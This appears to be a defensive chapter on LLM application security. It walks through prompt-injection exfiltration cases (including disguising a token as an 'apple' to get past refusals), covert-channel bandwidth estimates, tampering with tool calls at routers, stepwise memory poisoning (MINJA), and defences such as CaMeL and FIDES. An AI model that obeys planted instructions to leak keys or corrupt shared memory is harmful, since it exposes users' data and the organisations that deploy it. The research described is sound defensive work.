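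The two demonstrations call for different defences. In Darktrace's test, the files arrived in the victim's own workspace, where an administrator could find them unless the attacker deleted them first. Cancelling the stolen key would also have cut off the attacker. In PromptArmor's case, the victim had no key to cancel, and the files went to an account he could not see. An employee with a personal key could use the same route deliberately.

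A list of approved domains can't stop either attack, because the provider's address has to be on it. The organisation would need to check which account each request uses. It could send all model traffic through its own gateway, which would discard any key that came with a request and add the organisation's own. This would have stopped PromptArmor's upload but not Darktrace's, which used the organisation's own account. To stop Darktrace's, the gateway would also have to block file uploads and memory stores from machines that don't need them.

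### Tool calls that send or publish

An assistant that can send email, post comments or open web pages can also send data to an attacker. An attacker who has stolen an employee's session can ask the assistant to do this. An attacker without a credential needs to get instructions into something the assistant reads. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. He argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three, and that the ability to send information out is generally the easiest to remove.

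Data theft through instructions planted in text that a model reads is still hard to prevent completely. Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack that began with a support email. The target company's software turned the email into a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work, and a developer asked the coding tool Cursor to look at the ticket. The ticket contained instructions to find an access token in the code and open a web address with the token in it. Models often refuse to steal keys, so the instructions called the token an apple and described what it looked like. The tool followed the instructions at least some of the time. Restricting where the tool can connect is therefore a better safeguard than relying on the model to refuse.

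Google's Antigravity, another coding tool, did have such a control, a list of approved sites. PromptArmor got around it in November 2025 with instructions hidden in tiny type on a web page presented as a programming guide. Antigravity refused by default to open files that the developer had marked as private, but the model read them by running a command instead. It could then send out their contents because the approved sites included a public service that records every request it receives, where an attacker with an account could read them.

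Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages was stricter and let the model open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. This blocked the usual trick of writing private data into a new address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, as Ayush Paul discovered in 2026. He built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to a page with another set of letters. A false security notice told the model to spell out the user's name by following the links.

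Each page request conveys one of 26 letters, or $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits, so a ten-letter name takes ten requests. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

These attacks produce a web request from the developer's machine or the provider's servers, often to an approved site and sometimes with nothing suspicious in any single address. An organisation can detect them more easily in the tool's log than on the network, because the log shows which page or ticket the model had just read and which address it requested next. The organisation can also restrict who the model can send messages to, or require a person to approve each message. Approval works only if the person can see what the message contains and gets few enough requests that she reads them.

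### Links and images that carry data when displayed

An assistant with no tool for sending data can still leak it through its answers. Many chat applications display images that the model includes in its output. To show an image, the reader's browser requests it from the address in the answer. If hostile instructions have made the model put private data into that address, the request delivers the data to whoever runs the server. This happens without a click, whereas an ordinary link leaks the data only if someone opens it.

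The attacker needs to get text into the model's input and find an application that loads the image. The employee's browser sends the request, so it does not appear in the application's record of tool calls. A site can restrict where browsers load its images from by setting a content security policy. This is the natural way to stop the leak, but researchers have bypassed such policies at several companies.

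Salesforce's policy still approved a domain that the company had allowed to expire. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and submitted hostile instructions through a form for potential customers. When a Salesforce user asked the assistant about that entry, customer data appeared in the researchers' server logs. Salesforce corrected the policy and added a separate check on links the assistant produces. Superhuman, an email company, had approved a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. Requesting a form's web address can save text included in that address to the form, so one hostile email was enough to send the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's form. Superhuman fixed the problem quickly.

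Willison describes a case from May 2026 that combines a tool call with an image. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval, presumably because a message to oneself seems harmless. These emails could include external images. When the user opened one, the request for the image could carry to the attacker a download link for a file in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. Anyone with the link could download the file directly from Microsoft.

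Applications can avoid the problem by not loading outside images in model output, though they would lose some charts and logos. They can instead keep a list of approved image hosts, but then somebody has to check regularly that the organisation still controls each domain and that none of them stores what visitors send.

### How much data each route can carry

A thief who wants an entire archive has fewer options than one who wants a password. Suppose he gets sixty replies a minute, each of 1,000 tokens or about 4 KB of English text. That makes 86,400 replies a day:

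$$86{,}400 \times 4{,}000 \text{ bytes} \approx 346 \text{ MB}$$

If a filter checks the replies, he might try to hide the data in harmless-looking text. In general terms, the choice between two equally natural wordings can stand for a 0 or a 1. This requires some control over how the model writes, and a thief who calls the service from his own machine has no reason to bother. A rate of 0.1 bit per token is an assumption chosen for illustration, and it gives

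$$86{,}400 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.1 \text{ bits} = 8.64 \text{ million bits} \approx 1.1 \text{ MB}$$

The table compares these rates with a file upload. An AWS access key and its secret have 60 characters between them, or 480 bits.

| Route | Amount per day | Time for 1 GB | An AWS key and its secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text in replies | 346 MB | 2.9 days | Part of one reply |
| Hidden text at 0.1 bit per token | 1.1 MB | About 2.5 years | Five replies |
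| File upload | Depends on the connection and the provider's limits | Three uploads in Darktrace's test | One small upload |

Hidden text is too slow for stealing a large archive, but at this pace it could carry a credential in five seconds. The retrieval index in the earlier example is between the two in size. If each of its 10,000 passages has 200 tokens, the whole index is about 8 MB. Sending it would take 33 minutes in plain replies without repeats, and about a week in hidden text.

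Limiting the volume of output therefore helps protect against the theft of archives. The plain-text route would produce 86.4 million tokens a day, which the account's owner would probably notice on the bill. But a key is too short for any practical volume limit to stop its theft. Even a small leak can expose a lot of data, as in the OneDrive case, where a link of perhaps a few hundred characters gave access to a file of any size. Keeping such links and keys away from the model is a better defense than measuring how much it outputs.

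### Prompts read by the provider or a reseller

A thief inside the provider doesn't need any of these routes or the customer's credentials, because the customer already sends its data to the provider. The customer's logs show only its own requests and normal answers.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an experiment that detected this kind of theft. HD Moore, creator of the security-testing tool Metasploit, is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial security company. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained web links and credentials that the team had used nowhere else, including working AWS keys for empty accounts. Anyone who tried one must have got it from that prompt. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), the team could trace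 each attempt to the model, router and privacy setting of the original request.

The team concluded that attackers were stealing data from three companies that run models for others. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, and the earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, the attacker took all of the couple of hundred AWS keys that the team had sent to one provider, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) adds that some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore's team infers from this pattern that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived, but none of the three providers has confirmed it.

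The thief tested some keys within hours. He searched the accounts for stored files and more secrets, and tried to add users to keep his access. He also tried to enable models in Amazon Bedrock, so he was using stolen prompts to look for the kind of access that LLMjackers sell. The planted keys led to tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Secrets from two of the breached providers turned up on the same rented server, which suggests that one attacker breached both.

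In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a setting called zero data retention, under which the provider does not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. If the attacker copies a request on arrival, deleting the provider's copy afterward does not protect the data.

The team also found people reading prompts without breaking into anything. On one marketplace, sellers offer access to models, and each request goes to the cheapest offer. Some sellers, apparently individuals on home internet connections, set low prices, turned on logging and read the prompts they received. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. He also tested several AWS keys. One of these had come through a different router, which was passing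 some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling its customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

Customers can't easily see which companies handle their requests. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that a request often passes through several companies, each of which can see the entire prompt and answer. To trace these companies, Moore's team put an image link in each request and recorded which systems opened it. They also sent slightly faulty requests, because each router adds its own wrapping to the error message from the next one. Of the roughly 2,000 routes they traced, several hundred included a system they could not identify.

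Between July and October, the systems of a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts the team sent to the lab's models. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked for zero retention or no data collection. The same happened with some prompts sent to American companies that resell the lab's models. In one case, somebody posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after the team sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

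The Hacker News reports the conclusion that whoever posted the link had a stored copy of the full prompt, since Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link. That is likely but not certain, because the link could also have come from a log containing only links. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, described such a log on 24 November. Its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including requests marked for zero retention, and had automatically opened some of those links. The company says it has turned this off on the routes it has checked and deleted the recorded links, and that it found no sign of prompts or answers reaching outsiders in any other way. Even if this explanation is complete, opening a private link can itself be a leak.

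OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company, a large gateway, responded by removing three providers and taking 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models) off its list of zero-retention services. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that it took some of these endpoints off the list only as a precaution. The testing showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither company has named the three providers it refers to or said whether they are the same three.

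Several providers have confirmed incidents with different causes. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns prompts that customers sent in June and July. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Dragos* that an AI coding agent had mistakenly published an access token in a public code repository. Someone used the token to download stored prompt samples, then searched them for credentials. At Phala, an attacker took over a server that lacked the company's full protections and for more than two weeks could read requests to one DeepSeek model. At Novita, a routing error sent some customers' requests to MiniMax's own service.

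NEAR AI (2026) disclosed that an intruder had exploited a flaw in SGLang, the software that runs its models. On 8 November the intruder could have viewed requests as a server processed them, including those in the company's confidential mode. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Fireworks AI disclosed a breach that exposed some customers' conversations with Notion's AI assistant. It was the company's second incident. Its servers held the chats of Notion users who may never have heard of Fireworks AI.

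Whether zero retention would help against a leak depends on the cause. The thief at Together AI took samples that the company had stored, so zero retention would have prevented that theft. Together AI has since made it the default for new accounts. Zero retention could not have protected requests at Phala and NEAR AI, where intruders could read them during processing.

Moore's results also bear on whether thieves want data or only computing power. They show that somebody was copying whole prompts for months, almost certainly including real customers' requests that passed through the same systems. But the planted secrets could reveal a thief only if the thief used a credential or opened a link. Someone who read a prompt for its business content would have gone undetected. The three breaches are therefore a minimum, and the experiment can't measure how much thieves wanted anything besides keys.

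A customer can do little to prevent theft at another company, but it can reduce the number of companies that see its prompts. Dragos advises customers to choose the providers behind a gateway themselves, to check that privacy settings change where requests go, and to avoid reseller marketplaces. A customer that buys directly from the company running the model has to trust only one outside party. On OpenRouter, a customer can restrict a request to zero-retention endpoints, but turning off training in the account settings does not exclude providers that keep data. Keeping passwords, keys and private links out of prompts limits the damage wherever a leak occurs, and planting fake credentials in prompts can help reveal a leak.

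An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send prompts to anyone. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and the company thinks that for most teams, running a model locally makes sense only for the most sensitive work.

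## When other software executes a model's output

A model's answer is only text until another program acts on it. In the retailer's support assistant, this happens when the application turns a tool call into a refund. It can also happen in a database, a command line or a web browser. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, uses the term "improper output handling" for passing a model's output to other components without enough checking and cleaning (*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*). OWASP's 2023/24 list called it "insecure output handling", according to Coralogix, a company that sells monitoring software.

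Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, including a thief with an employee's session or a customer who files a ticket. OWASP therefore compares passing unchecked output to other software with giving users indirect access to extra functions. Someone who controls the gateway can rewrite the model's answer directly. The program that receives the output usually can't distinguish these cases, so its checks have to work for all of them.

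### Where text becomes an instruction

Suppose the assistant looks up orders by surname. The model extracts the surname from the ticket, and the application pastes it between quotation marks in a database query. A surname that contains a quotation mark ends the quoted text early, and the database treats whatever follows as part of the command. This is called SQL injection, after the usual language for database queries, and it is much older than language models. The altered query runs with the permissions of the application's database account, no matter who wrote the ticket.

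A parameterised query prevents this. The application sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and sends the surname separately, so the database never interprets the surname as a command. This works as long as the model supplies only values. Some organisations let the model write the whole query so that staff can ask questions in plain English, which leaves no fixed command to protect. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks such a feature to delete every table, and the database does so unless something checks the query first.

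The better guard in that case is to have separate accounts for reading and writing, and to give the model's queries only the reading one. If that account has no permission to write, a flaw in the software connecting the model to the database can't grant it. The vulnerable database connector that Park cites was meant to provide read-only access to PostgreSQL databases, but a flaw let queries get around the restriction. The flaw had been public for more than a year, and the copy on Docker Hub still contained it. That copy disappeared shortly after Trend Micro reported the problem in January 2026.

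A read-only account can still give an agent access to too much data. Park notes that ordinary role permissions control which tables an agent can reach, but not which rows. PostgreSQL can also restrict rows, but this separates customers' data only if the application tells the database whose request it is handling. Park's team hid text in a passport image that an agent was processing for an identity check, and the agent gave out other customers' records. The team tried this on 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and it worked fully or partly against nearly every vendor. Park also argues that inconsistent refusals offer little protection. If a model refuses nine times out of ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who files ten tickets has a $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$ chance of succeeding at least once.

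Shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer, give an attacker more freedom than database queries do. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a coding agent's tools run on the developer's machine, so its commands run with the developer's permissions. A support assistant doesn't need a shell. If it has to convert an attachment, the application can start one fixed program and pass it the file name as a separate argument, which works like a parameterised query.

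A coding agent needs to write its own commands, so developers can't fix the command in advance and treat the model's output only as data. Reading each command before it runs is an unreliable check, because a harmless-looking command may start a script that does something else. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a shell that tracks what data has gone into a command and applies its rules only when the command tries to access a file or the network. It includes a procedure for approving exceptions, because blocking alone can interrupt legitimate work. Model output can also be dangerous when there is no attacker in the conversation. OWASP warns that a model may recommend a software package that doesn't exist, and a criminal can register the invented name and wait for developers to install it.

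If the retailer's application inserts the assistant's answer into a web page unchanged, and the answer contains a script, the employee's browser runs the script as though the retailer had written it. The script can then do what she can do while logged in. This is called cross-site scripting. The application can guard against it by escaping the output before display, which means replacing the characters that mark code with codes that the browser shows as ordinary characters. OWASP stresses that the escaping must suit the destination. The same answer may end up in a web page, an email template and a file name, and text that is safe in one can be dangerous in another. A content security policy, described earlier as a way to limit where images load from, can also limit which scripts run if the escaping fails.

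When a model makes a tool call, the application turns the text into an action, normally under its own service account, so the application could become a confused deputy. The application can check each call against a schema, which lists the fields a call may contain, their types and sometimes their allowed values. This check rejects an unknown function, a sentence where a number belongs, or a reason code that isn't on the list. The schema should also include as few functions as possible. In another OWASP scenario, a chatbot's reply goes unchecked to an extension that also has administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking what tools send back to the model in the same way, since a field meant for "true" or "false" can otherwise carry a paragraph of instructions.

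Such checks add almost no overhead when they run, but they are slow to write. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes field-by-field rules for 24 tool endpoints with a total of 149 fields. The first audit found 18 gaps. Some destinations had no limits, some free-text fields were too broad, and some rules accepted an approval written in ordinary language, which a model could have produced by itself.

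The application can ask a person to approve any call that can't be undone. Frequent requests make people less vigilant, as Microsoft's *Information-flow control* also warns, so a retailer would probably do better to reserve approvals for large payments and deletions, and to delay other actions so that they can be cancelled.

### Tool calls altered on the way back

A gateway can change a correct tool call before the application receives it. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the application's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a separate one to the provider. The gateway therefore holds the prompt and the answer as plain text. It can leave the tool's name and the call's format unchanged and replace only the address from which a command downloads software.

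Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, measured how often this happens among cheap third-party routers (gateways that serve many providers). They bought access to 28 routers on online marketplaces and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, explains that the researchers ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, carried out every tool call that came back, and watched for unexpected files, processes and network connections.

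One paid router and eight free ones replaced commands or software packages with an attacker's. In another test, researchers planted AWS credentials in the traffic, and somebody later used credentials that had passed through 17 of the free routers. One malicious router among the 28 paid ones is too few to show whether paid routers are safer. The sample also left out routers for large companies, so the 2% overall rate is weak evidence about a gateway that a retailer would buy under contract.

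Nine is a minimum, because two of the free routers hid what they were doing. One altered nothing in the first 50 requests, and the other acted only when an agent was running without human approval on a project in the programming languages Rust or Go. A customer who tested either router with ten sample questions would have seen no tampering.

An attacker can also gain control of an honest router. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected relays as decoys, and other people's services began sending traffic through them. That traffic came to about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval, so whoever controlled the relay could have chosen the commands.

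A stolen credential can have the same effect on software that a company runs itself. In March 2026 somebody published malicious versions of the gateway LiteLLM, which Crosley traces to a stolen PyPI publishing token. Those versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Code running in the gateway could also have rewritten tool calls. A thief who has only the retailer's model key can't do this, because the model's answers to the retailer don't pass through any system the thief controls.

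Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested what coding agents do with an altered call. They recorded real programming sessions, replayed them through their own router, and inserted one malicious call in each run. They used 400 such calls on three tasks. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of them in any of the configurations tested. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction is an instruction in the model's prompt, so it doesn't stop a call that the router inserted. The agents also kept working on their assigned tasks. In Claude Code, task success fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model, so a developer would often get a working fix along with the attacker's addition.

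The two teams got very different results from an allowlist, which blocks commands that mention unlisted domains or packages. In Liu and colleagues' synthetic tests, it stopped all 1,000 altered commands and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, it stopped only 31% to 44%. The results probably differ because Liu's 1,000 commands all downloaded or installed something unlisted, whereas Fu's 400 calls included deliberate bugs and edits to files, which may name no domain or package. In Liu's tests, the allowlist stopped none of the altered commands when the attacker knew about the list and put his code on an approved domain.

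Fu and colleagues also had a separate model review each call. This stopped 39% to 64% of the altered calls, depending on the reviewer and on how well the router had disguised the change. About half of the calls one reviewer blocked were harmless. The review requests went straight to the provider. If they had gone through the same router, it could have changed the verdicts too, which is how the agents' built-in review failed.

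A signature from the provider would address the problem more directly. Liu and colleagues propose that it cover the model's name, the tool, its arguments and a one-time number from the client, so that nobody can alter the call or replay an old one. They found no major provider that offers this. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* instead proposes running the router on hardware that can prove to the client what code it is running. For now, a customer who wants to be sure a tool call came from the model has to connect to the provider directly. A signature wouldn't keep the router from copying secrets, and it would be just as valid on a call the model produced by following instructions in a customer's ticket.

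### Labels that follow the data

Filters look for bad calls by checking their contents. Information-flow control instead tracks where each piece of data came from and controls what that data may influence. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft, apply it to language models.

CaMeL builds on Willison's proposal to divide the work between a model that can act and a model that reads untrusted text. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to summarise a ticket and email the summary to the returns team.

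1. A planning model reads her request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the ticket, summarise it, send the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the ticket in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the ticket and writes the summary, which goes into another variable.
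4. The interpreter attaches two labels to each value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one records the value's sources and the other who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these labels with the organisation's rules. It can refuse, for example, to email the summary to someone who may not read the ticket.

An instruction in the ticket to email a stranger can spoil the summary, but it can't add a second email to the program, which the planning model has already written. If that program has more than one branch, the instruction can influence which one runs.

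FIDES doesn't fix the whole plan in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data a label $(t, R)$, where $t$ is either trusted or untrusted and $R$ is the set of people allowed to read it. Anything derived from two pieces of data gets the stricter combination:

$$(t_1, R_1) \sqcup (t_2, R_2) = (\max(t_1, t_2),\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

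Here untrusted ranks higher than trusted. One rule lets a consequential call run only if its label is trusted. Another lets information go to a group of recipients only if all of them are in $R$. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant answering Alex's email. Priya sends a message containing sales figures, which only she and Alex may read. Marco sends another, which only he and Alex may read. Only Alex may read a reply based on both messages, so the assistant can't send it to Marco without asking.

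If untrusted text entered the conversation, everything the model wrote afterwards would be untrusted too, and the assistant could do very little. FIDES therefore puts such text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. It can also have a second model answer a question about the contents, with the answer limited to yes or no. An organisation may decide to trust such an answer, because one bit is too small to carry an instruction.

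### What the labels prevent and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and attacks hidden in the data the tasks use. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate runs.

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
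| Simple agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Simple agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The average over the four groups falls from 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES. That is a large drop, though the simple agent with the same checks averages only 42%. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the simple agent roughly doubled. The banking tasks suffered because many ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the rules block the payment. Refunds have the same problem because the reason for a refund is usually in the customer's own words.

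The counts of zero successful attacks against FIDES depend on how success is defined. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, which Costa and colleagues excluded after checking each discrepancy by hand. They excluded, among other cases, attacks that change the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions or revealing anything confidential. That is reasonable for a test of information flow, but it could exclude an attack that puts a false sentence in a refund request.

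*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL originally eliminated nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo to test CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others, and made 949 attacks on each of five models. With CaMeL in every agent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

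The few remaining attacks all exploited the handover between agents. A coordinating agent would include text from a web page in its message to another agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded. An organisation can therefore protect each agent individually and still leave the messages between them open to attack.

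Newer models make the benefit harder to measure. None of the 949 attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, and only 1.5% worked on Claude Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as immunity, because large tests with attackers who adapt their methods have found successful attacks on every frontier model tested. CaMeL also still lowers task completion. On another benchmark, of 112 professional tasks, completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points with the two strongest models. The researchers left out CaMeL's rules about data, so their attack rates measure how well it prevents unplanned actions, but not whether it would catch a false value inside a planned one.

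Other recent designs try to reduce the number of tasks that fail because of the protection. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for a permitted way forward when it blocks a call, such as a one-time approval or a separate branch that reads the untrusted text and returns only a value from a fixed list. In the paper's tests, the system completed 64% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds, in an analysis that runs no language model, that giving the sensitive tools to particular agents reduces these failures. The extra model calls also cost money. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies labels to agents that use a web browser, estimates a cost of $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without protection.

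Developers can already try some of this. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as an experimental part of the company's software for building agents. A developer can set FIDES to ask a person instead of blocking a call. But if the developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats the tool's data as trusted and public. Microsoft has asked users whether the default should be stricter, and it should be for a system that pays out money.

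Labeling also works only if the trusted sources are trustworthy. In the version that Microsoft developed with GitHub, files in private code repositories count as trusted because outsiders can't write to them. But a thief with a stolen credential for such a repository can add text to its files, and the system would label that text as trusted.

### One refund with three possible errors

Suppose a customer paid $80 by card for a kettle and writes that it arrived broken. The assistant proposes a refund call with five fields: the order number, the amount, the card to refund, a reason code from a list of six, and a sentence of explanation. The table shows how different checks would treat three errors in that call.

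| Check | Pays the attacker's card | Pays $800 instead of $80 | Says "damaged" when the kettle works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Misses it if the card number is well formed | Catches it only if the maximum is below $800 | Misses it |
| Comparison with the order | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Provider's signature | Catches it if a gateway made the change | Catches it if a gateway made the change | Catches it if a gateway made the change |
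| Information-flow labels | Catch it if the card must come from a trusted source | Catch it if the amount must come from a trusted source | Block honest claims as well |
| Inspection of the returned kettle | Misses it | Misses it | Usually catches it |

The call shouldn't include the card number. If the refund program always pays the card on the order, no model output can redirect the money. By Meta's account, attackers were able to take over Instagram accounts through its support assistant because a comparison of this kind was missing. The program should also confirm that the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket.

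For the amount $a$, the program needs the price paid $p$ and the total already refunded $r$:

$$0 < a \le p - r$$

If the customer has already received $30, the most he can get is $50. The program has to take $p$ and $r$ from the order database, since a model that gets the amount wrong may get these wrong too. Kravchenko and colleagues' system can make a call depend on what has happened before, but its log includes only actions that a tool has reported as successful. A refund that times out may or may not have gone through, so the retailer needs to find out which before allowing another.

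The formula can't show that $80 is the right amount, because that depends on why the customer is owed money. If the customer is owed $10 for a late delivery and the call specifies $80, the arithmetic is still correct.

Format checks miss a false reason, however elaborate their rules, because they examine only the call, and an honest customer with a broken kettle can produce exactly the same call as a liar with a working one. Limiting the reason to six codes leaves at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits, which is too little for a hidden instruction but enough for a false "damaged". Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that in their own design a compromised branch can still choose a false value from the permitted list.

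The evidence has to come from outside the explanation, and its source depends on the claim. If the claim is that the warehouse has received the kettle, the application can check the warehouse's records instead of relying on the explanation. In a similar example from Zhang and colleagues, text hidden in a product review contains a claim that the user has authorised a tip and an instruction to call the payment tool. A genuine authorisation would be on record. But no record shows whether the kettle was broken when the customer opened the box. The retailer can ask for the kettle back before paying, or decide that $80 isn't worth the trouble of a return.

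A second model could look for evidence, but the results in retail are not encouraging so far. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a checker that follows a support case step by step and audits the evidence for each action, at a cost of $0.34 to $0.56 per case. In telecoms support, it raised the rate of consistent success by 42 percentage points over an ordinary agent. In retail, the gain was 1.8 points, with a confidence interval from −7.0 to +10.5, so the checker may have made no difference.

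The same explanation can mislead an employee who has to approve the refund. She is less likely to be misled if the screen shows the order, the delivery and the customer's earlier refunds directly from the database, separately from the model's summary. Her approval should also cover only the exact call she saw. Kravchenko and colleagues' system limits approvals this way, so nobody can change the amount afterward or reuse her approval for a second refund.

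If refunds can go only to the card used for the order and can't exceed the amount paid, a lying customer can get back at most what he paid for his own orders, and keep the goods. An attacker with a stolen employee session could refund other people's orders, but the money would go to those people. The retailer would still lose money even though the attacker gained nothing, so a daily limit on each employee's refunds is also worth having.

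## When a model's output is stored and read again

A wrong refund costs the retailer money once, but the explanation that came with it can keep causing problems if the application stores it. Suppose the assistant summarizes every closed ticket and adds the summary to the retrieval index, so that staff can see how colleagues handled similar cases. One customer's false claim that a certain kettle always arrives broken then becomes part of the retailer's records. When another employee later opens a ticket about that kettle, the assistant retrieves the summary, and she can't tell that it is based on a customer's lie.

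Validating tool calls doesn't prevent this, because at first the application only saves text. Researchers call planting false material where a model will later read or learn from it "poisoning". The table compares six places where an attacker can do this.

| Store | What the attacker needs | What brings the false material back | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent memory | An account, if users share the memory; otherwise, text that the victim's agent will read | A similar question or, in some agents, any new session | Until somebody deletes it |
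| Retrieval index | Write access, or a way to get text summarised into the index | A question close to the passage in meaning | Until somebody deletes the passage and its source |
| Answer cache | An account that shares the cache | A question with a similar embedding | Until the entry expires |
| Feedback used for training | An account that can rate answers | Any related question, because the model itself has changed | Until the developer replaces the model |
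| Fine-tuning job | Write access to the training data, or the right to start a job and put the result into use | Any related question | Until the application returns to an earlier model |
| System instructions | Write access to the place where the application keeps them | Every request | Until somebody restores the old text |

### Memory that several users share

An agent with long-term memory saves records of past tasks and retrieves the relevant ones later. If all its users share one memory, anyone with an account can influence what the agent does for the others. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an attack called MINJA, which requires only asking questions and reading the answers. One target was an agent that looks up hospital records. For each new question, it retrieves the most similar past questions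 and its reasoning for them, and uses them as examples. The attack makes it return patient B's data when somebody asks about patient A.

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now stored under B.
2. The agent looks up B, and the memory saves the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with a shorter note each time. The agent retrieves its own earlier records as examples and keeps looking up B.
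4. Eventually he leaves the note out. The memory now holds a normal question about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B.
5. A clinician asks about A, the agent retrieves these records, and she gets B's data.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on the hospital agent, a shopping agent and an agent that answered exam questions. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced malicious reasoning that was saved to memory, and 76.8% of later questions about the target triggered it. The second rate was 57% for swapping patients and 98.9% for swapping products in the shopping agent running on GPT-4o.

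The conditions favoured the attacker. The hospital agent's memory started with four honest records, and the other memories started empty. The researchers mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 honest ones, none of which concerned the target. When they raised the number of honest queries from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rates for swapping medications and products stayed above 80%.

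Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the patient attack with six honest records already in memory, two of them about the targeted patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 53% to zero with a small Llama model. These results probably differ from MINJA's partly because the attack was weaker, with only two poisoned queries each time. When they sent four, and the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, the success rate with GPT-4o-mini reached 38%. MINJA's high rates therefore seem most relevant to a new system, or to a subject that nobody has asked about yet, such as a product the retailer launched last week.

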